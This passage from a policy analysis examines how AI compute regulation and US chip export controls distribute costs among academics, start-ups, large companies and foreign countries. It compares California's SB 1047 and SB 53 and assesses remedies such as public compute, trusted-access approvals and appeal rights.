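Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and he had amended the bill to say so. The largest Llama model at the time had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well under the threshold, so Meta could have kept releasing it. The bill might have covered its successors. It wouldn't have banned their release, but Meta would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and nobody knew how a court would apply that to weights anyone could modify. Li's fear was reasonable, but it was a forecast of how Meta would react rather than a burden the bill placed on academics.

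Much richer opponents made similar arguments. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Li's start-up. After some amendments to the bill, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind modern AI, supported it.

Newsom seemed to take the complaint seriously. About two weeks before his decision, he said he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. But his veto message relied on a nearly opposite argument. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't account for whether a system was used in risky settings. If California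 had followed that reasoning, it would have regulated more small developers.

The bill's replacement helps show whose complaints had been effective. Newsom asked Li and two other experts to advise on a new approach, and a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Other size test | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in revenue, for the fullest duties |
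| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | Developers publish how they manage the risk |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | For customers who rent enough to train a covered model | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

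The revenue test helps well-funded start-ups, but most of the duties that disappeared would have fallen on companies like Google and Meta. At the 2024 bill's lower rate, a first violation involving a $140 million training run could have cost $14 million. An argument about academics and start-ups thus ended up relieving some of the largest companies in the world. This suggests that the complaint succeeded partly because large companies had reasons to repeat it, though the argument may still have been sincere and SB 53 may be the better law.

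Trump used the same argument in December 2025, when he ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws partly on the ground that 50 different sets of rules are hardest on start-ups. Congress had been less receptive. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### Has resentment spread to safety rules?

Bernabei and colleagues forecast that countries such as France, South Korea and Singapore would hesitate to join an American-led compute regime. Nobody can check this directly, because the United States hasn't offered them one, but some of these countries have made decisions that bear on the forecast.

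South Korea has probably lost more to chip controls than most American allies, yet it adopted its own compute-based safety rule. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to assess and reduce the models' risks. France, with Germany and Italy, did try to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models in 2023, but France mainly wanted to protect European start-ups such as Mistral, and American export controls had little to do with it.

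Singapore provides the most direct test. On 17 November 2026, the day after the chip rule came out, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke at a conference in San Francisco. Ng (2026) reports in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* that she talked about the new licences and then argued for shared responsibility for AI safety, of the kind that airlines and aircraft makers accept. She mentioned a proposal by Singapore, Norway and Finland for practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents. Her reported remarks gave no sign that the chip rule had made her less willing to co-operate on safety.

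Many governments want better access to compute, but they usually ask for it without rejecting safety rules. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that AI's benefits should be widely shared. The declaration mentioned a voluntary charter on access to the basic resources for AI. India had been in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, but during the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group working on secure chip supply chains.

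At the United Nations, the main resistance has come from the United States. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The following February it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised global control of AI. Most of the countries that American chip rules had put in lower tiers voted for the panel.

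China has linked its complaints about export controls to AI governance more openly than any other country. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which was plainly a criticism of export controls. It also called for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their risk. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI co-operation organisation based in Shanghai. These proposals offer an alternative to governments that feel unfairly treated. Neither includes a limit on training compute, so they don't show whether China would accept one while the United States withholds chips.

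Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may provide a better test. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes China, as well as Brazil and Indonesia, which both need the new American licences. If Brazil asks for easier access to chips in return for signing, that would be good evidence that the grievance has spread. No such demand has been reported yet, but the plan is only days old.

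The safety bills now before the US Congress are weaker evidence of foreign resentment, because they were written mainly with American developers in mind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Brazil's objection to being denied chips gives it no obvious reason to oppose these bills. But a foreign government might oppose them if the department that licenses its chips also decided which American models its citizens could use.

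An indirect effect is easier to find. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American policy has become so unpredictable that friendly countries should be wary of relying on AI systems they don't control, and links this to the growth of national AI programmes. It still recommends compute thresholds, as long as allies share them. A government that followed this advice would buy chips from more than one supplier and also support safety rules. Resentment of American chip policy could then weaken American control over compute without reducing support for regulating it, although rules that depend on a few suppliers would become harder to enforce.

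## Can the costs be shared more fairly without weakening the rules?

The costs can be shared more fairly to some extent without weakening the rules. Governments can pay for academics' computing time, or give foreign companies a proper hearing, without making smuggling easier. Exemptions are riskier, because a company that regulators worry about may also qualify. The merits of each remedy therefore depend on whose costs it lowers, what gap it opens in the rules, and whether any government has tried it.

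### Exemptions by revenue, spending or purpose

California exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its most extensive duties. This spares small businesses, but it can also spare well-funded AI start-ups, which can spend investors' money long before they earn any of their own. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that has raised $2 billion could spend $140 million on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and still have only the lighter duties. Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

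A spending threshold would cover that start-up. The vetoed SB 1047 set one at $100 million for a single training run, and valued computing at market prices so that a company couldn't get under the threshold by owning its chips. But training gets cheaper as algorithms improve. The third row below shows the same start-up training an equally capable model a year later, after a sixfold improvement in algorithms.

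| Developer | Revenue | Largest run (FLOP) | Cost of that run | Revenue over $500 million? | Run over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group with four H100s | None | 1.4 × 10²² | $19,000 | No | No |
| Start-up | $20 million | 10²⁶ | $140 million | No | Yes |
| Same start-up, a year later | $20 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million | No | No |
| Online retailer | $5 billion | 10²³ | $140,000 | Yes | No |

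Adding up a company's spending on all its large models would work better, because a lab that saves money on one run tends to spend it on the next. New York's legislature passed a version of this in 2025, with a $100 million threshold, but later amendments replaced it with California's revenue threshold. The same bill exempted universities doing academic research. Companies could not have used this exemption to avoid the rules by buying all the rights to a university's model, because the buyer would have taken on the developer's duties.

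Exemptions based on purpose are harder to police. The EU's AI Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, and the November 2026 chip rule exempts data centres that run commercial recommender systems for Chinese companies. BIS explained that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The chip exemption lowers costs for online shops and the data centres that serve them. But the same chips could also train a language model, and an outsider can't easily tell how a data centre is using them.

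The November rule also exempts small amounts of computing, up to a total of 12 million TPP across data centres that share workloads. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, which would give it 7,000 chips while keeping every operator under the limit. It couldn't easily use them for one big training run, but it could run finished models on them for a great many customers.

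### Public compute

Governments can also leave the rules unchanged and give chips to the people who lack them. This helps academics whatever the cause of their shortage, which matters because high prices explain more of it than regulation does. It also creates almost no loophole in the rules, because officials choose the users and can see who uses the machines.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire two years later, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has helped about 900 research teams and educators, and that a new operations centre will get $35 million over five years. That money pays for a website, training and co-ordination. The computing comes from federal and academic machines and from companies. NSF, the agency in charge, counts more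 than 25 private partners. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years.

Britain owns the machines in its AI Research Resource, which had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch in July 2025, according to a minister's answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). India instead subsidises the rental of GPUs owned by private cloud companies. With the subsidy, researchers and start-ups paid an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour in 2025.

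| | Chips | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | Other owners' machines | $35 million over five years for the operations centre |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel | Up to £2 billion for all public compute until 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 at the end of 2025 | About $1.2 billion over five years, including work other than computing |
| xAI's Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | About $7 billion for the hardware |

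The last row is a private cluster, the largest in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. On the earlier assumptions about speed, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Britain's Nvidia machine, Isambard-AI, would need about 530 days and could do nothing else in that time. The government plans to expand the British resource twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard's chips would be about 109,000, just over half the number in that single private cluster in 2025.

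Few academics want to train a frontier model, though, and these programmes make a real difference to ordinary research. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guide for applicants, first-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months. The full allocation would be worth $20,000 at $2 an hour and is more than enough to train Pythia-6.9B, which would take eight H100s a month. A route for larger projects offered up to 150,000 hours but closed to applicants in January 2026.

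Salmon reports that an official evaluation found that 43 British universities had used the resource for 414 projects, and that a large majority of surveyed users thought access was worth the effort of applying. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but the evaluators saw signs that it was becoming tight, partly because a government venture fund now also gives computing time to start-ups.

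None of this helps the data-centre company in São Paulo. British projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. European countries already share some machines, so a researcher in Portugal can apply for time on a supercomputer in Finland, but no government has offered anything similar to the countries its chip controls affect. The controls themselves could fund such a scheme. If the American tariff on H200 sales to China raised $600 million in a quarter, that would have been enough to rent about 34,000 H100s for a year. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments, so the tariff wouldn't be a dependable source of money.

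### Trusted access

Officials can also reduce the burden on honest buyers by checking them once instead of at every purchase. In October 2024, BIS opened its "validated end-user" programme to data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that once a data centre meets strict security standards, it can receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each order.

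Suppose the São Paulo company buys 500 H100s every quarter and each licence takes two months. If it would have rented out the chips 60 per cent of the time at $2 an hour, it loses about $3.5 million a year in revenue while it waits. A single approval would save most of that. But security has fixed costs, which again favour large companies. A $5 million upgrade comes to $2,500 a chip for a company with 2,000 chips and $25 a chip for one with 200,000.

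The United Arab Emirates has the best-known national arrangement, but it lets only listed organisations receive advanced chips without a licence, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). These are Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and the local subsidiaries of certain American companies. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, names the Emirati companies as G42 and Core42, and the American ones include Amazon, Apple and xAI.

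The government's approval doesn't cover state-owned companies, contractors or grant holders. An Abu Dhabi start-up working on a government grant therefore still needs a licence or its own approval. G42 and Core42's approval is also less secure than Amazon's. It ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise or they "become US companies", which the rule doesn't define.

Approval also has a price. The UAE promised matching investments in the United States. Few countries could afford to do the same, and such investments have no obvious connection with whether chips are safe in Abu Dhabi.

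Under trusted access, a company could pass its inspection and then divert the chips or rent them to someone it shouldn't. The Emirati rule limits this risk by keeping the restrictions on how buyers use chips and whom they serve. An approved company that wanted to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer would presumably still need a licence under the November rule. Repeat inspections would also help, since a company that expects to buy more chips could lose access to them if it broke the rules.

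Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati arrangement to become the template for other partner countries. Under a fairer template, BIS would publish its security conditions, and any company in Brazil or Malaysia could qualify by meeting them, regardless of how much its government invests. BIS is already willing to assess Emirati companies case by case, so the main change would be to assess companies from other countries in the same way and state the criteria in advance.

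### Checks that affect only large clusters

In principle, chips could have a built-in limit on how many can be connected. If H100s could connect only in groups of up to 256, a small company could buy them without a licence, and nobody would need to know what it used them for. A group of 256 would take about 31 years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

But it would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months, so better algorithms would gradually make the limit too loose. The limit would also do little to restrict the use of finished models, since 100 separate groups can serve customers as well as one big cluster. Someone might link the groups over ordinary networks or tamper with the chips. Millions of chips without such a limit are already in use.

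*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists making hardware tamper-proof, verifying a chip's location and classifying what a cluster is doing among the unsolved problems. It describes many of the tools it surveys as hypothetical. It also warns that hardware built to monitor the largest developers could let someone spy on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

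Even a good classifier would create work for innocent customers. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a year, ten of which are forbidden training runs, and the classifier judges each job correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would flag about 110 jobs, of which about 100 would be harmless. The customers running those harmless jobs would then have to explain their work to an outsider. A lab with unpublished research may find that worse than filling in a form about who owns it.

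Heim and colleagues proposed the least intrusive check available now. Only customers who rent compute in bulk would have to answer questions, but the check wouldn't show what anyone was training.

### A hearing before or after

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies about four months after publication to comply with most of its requirements. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, comments were due the same day most companies had to comply, so BIS couldn't have read them all before then. But the delay, which the November 2026 rule did not include, gave European governments and American companies time to object before anyone had lost a sale.

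| Rule | When the public could comment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools (2015 draft) | Before any requirement applied | A narrower rule took effect in 2022 |
| Chip controls of October 2022 | After officials imposed them | BIS revised them a year later |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Until most requirements were due to start | BIS dropped it two days before that date |
| November 2026 chip rule | For 60 days after it took effect | Comments are open until January 2027 |

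Commenting before a rule takes effect can prevent a loss that later comments could only shorten. If the São Paulo company has 2,000 H100s on order, it loses about $3.5 million in revenue during the 60-day comment period alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) suggests how long a company might then wait for changes. It revised the October 2022 controls more than a year after they came out, and it was also an interim rule.

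Officials have a good reason not to announce chip controls in advance, because buyers would rush to get chips before the rule started. Chinese factories stocked up on ASML's machines partly because they expected tighter limits. One compromise would be to require licences for very large orders immediately and consult for 60 days on the rules for smaller ones. A smuggler could still place many small orders during the consultation, but building a big cluster that way would be slow and fairly conspicuous.

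An expiry date on restrictions would give officials a reason to review the evidence again. BIS has already set one for G42 and Core42, but that date ends the companies' access to chips. The published summary of the November rule gives no end date for the restrictions on Brazil. If those lapsed after 18 months unless BIS renewed them with written reasons, the burden of proof would shift from Brazilian companies to BIS. Some smugglers might wait for the restrictions to expire, so BIS would have to decide on renewal well before then.

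Thresholds also need regular review, and California and the European Union offer two models. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments. The European method is faster, but it gives small developers less warning if the threshold falls.

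Companies that lose a licence decision would clearly be better off if they could appeal to someone outside the Commerce Department. The usual objection is that the evidence is secret. British courts deal with this in some national-security cases by appointing security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, who see the secret material and challenge it for the person affected. These lawyers generally can't discuss the material with the person they are helping, which is a serious flaw, but the system is still better than having nobody challenge the evidence.

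The United Nations had to make a similar change to its list of people suspected of links to al-Qaeda. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that Europe couldn't freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, without telling him the case against him. The following year the Security Council kept the list but created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal. BIS could offer a similar review to companies, and arguably to countries, without publishing what it knows about any smuggling ring.

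Governments could go further and give affected countries a formal role in decisions. Each CoCom member had a veto, but Washington would not accept one that the five countries could use to protect their own data centres. It would be more realistic to give a country the right to see the evidence in confidence and reply before BIS lists it. This wouldn't leave a gap in the controls, provided officials could act first in an emergency.

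### Would fairness make the rules too slow?

Supporters of the November rule think the United States has already waited too long. John Moolenaar, the committee chairman who welcomed it, said China had been exploiting gaps in the controls "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. If a Chinese lab can rent thousands of chips in Johor, it can keep training on them while the government consults. The hacking-tools rule shows how long the process can take, since the final version took effect almost seven years after the first American draft.

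Moolenaar's point can also support consulting first. BIS first said in 2009 that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts. After that long, officials could probably have taken another 60 days to hear from Malaysia. The risk of a rush for chips is a better argument for acting without notice than the age of the problem.

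A more serious objection is that exemptions encourage special pleading. Every company has a reason to describe itself as small, trusted or scientific, and those with the best lawyers will do it most convincingly. In California, arguments about academics and start-ups helped to free Google and Meta from duties. The Emirati deal went to a country with a lot of money to invest. A government can limit special pleading by using tests that large companies can't pass, such as a cap on total AI spending, and by publishing who gets each exemption and why. It can also offer public compute instead of exemptions, since a large company would gain little by posing as a university with few GPUs.

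Earlier controls only partly support the usual reply that fairness is worth the time because rules that feel imposed don't last. European governments openly broke the pipeline sanctions, and American researchers got the hacking-tools rule rewritten, but the unequal nuclear treaty has lasted for more than 50 years. Fairness may also earn little gratitude, judging by the Canadians who didn't notice their carbon tax rebates.

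The reply is strongest where a rule depends on other people's help. BIS can stop Nvidia from shipping chips to Malaysia without any Malaysian official's agreement, but it can't search warehouses in Johor. Malaysia's trade minister has asked for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, and if Washington shared them in confidence, Malaysian inspectors would know where to look.
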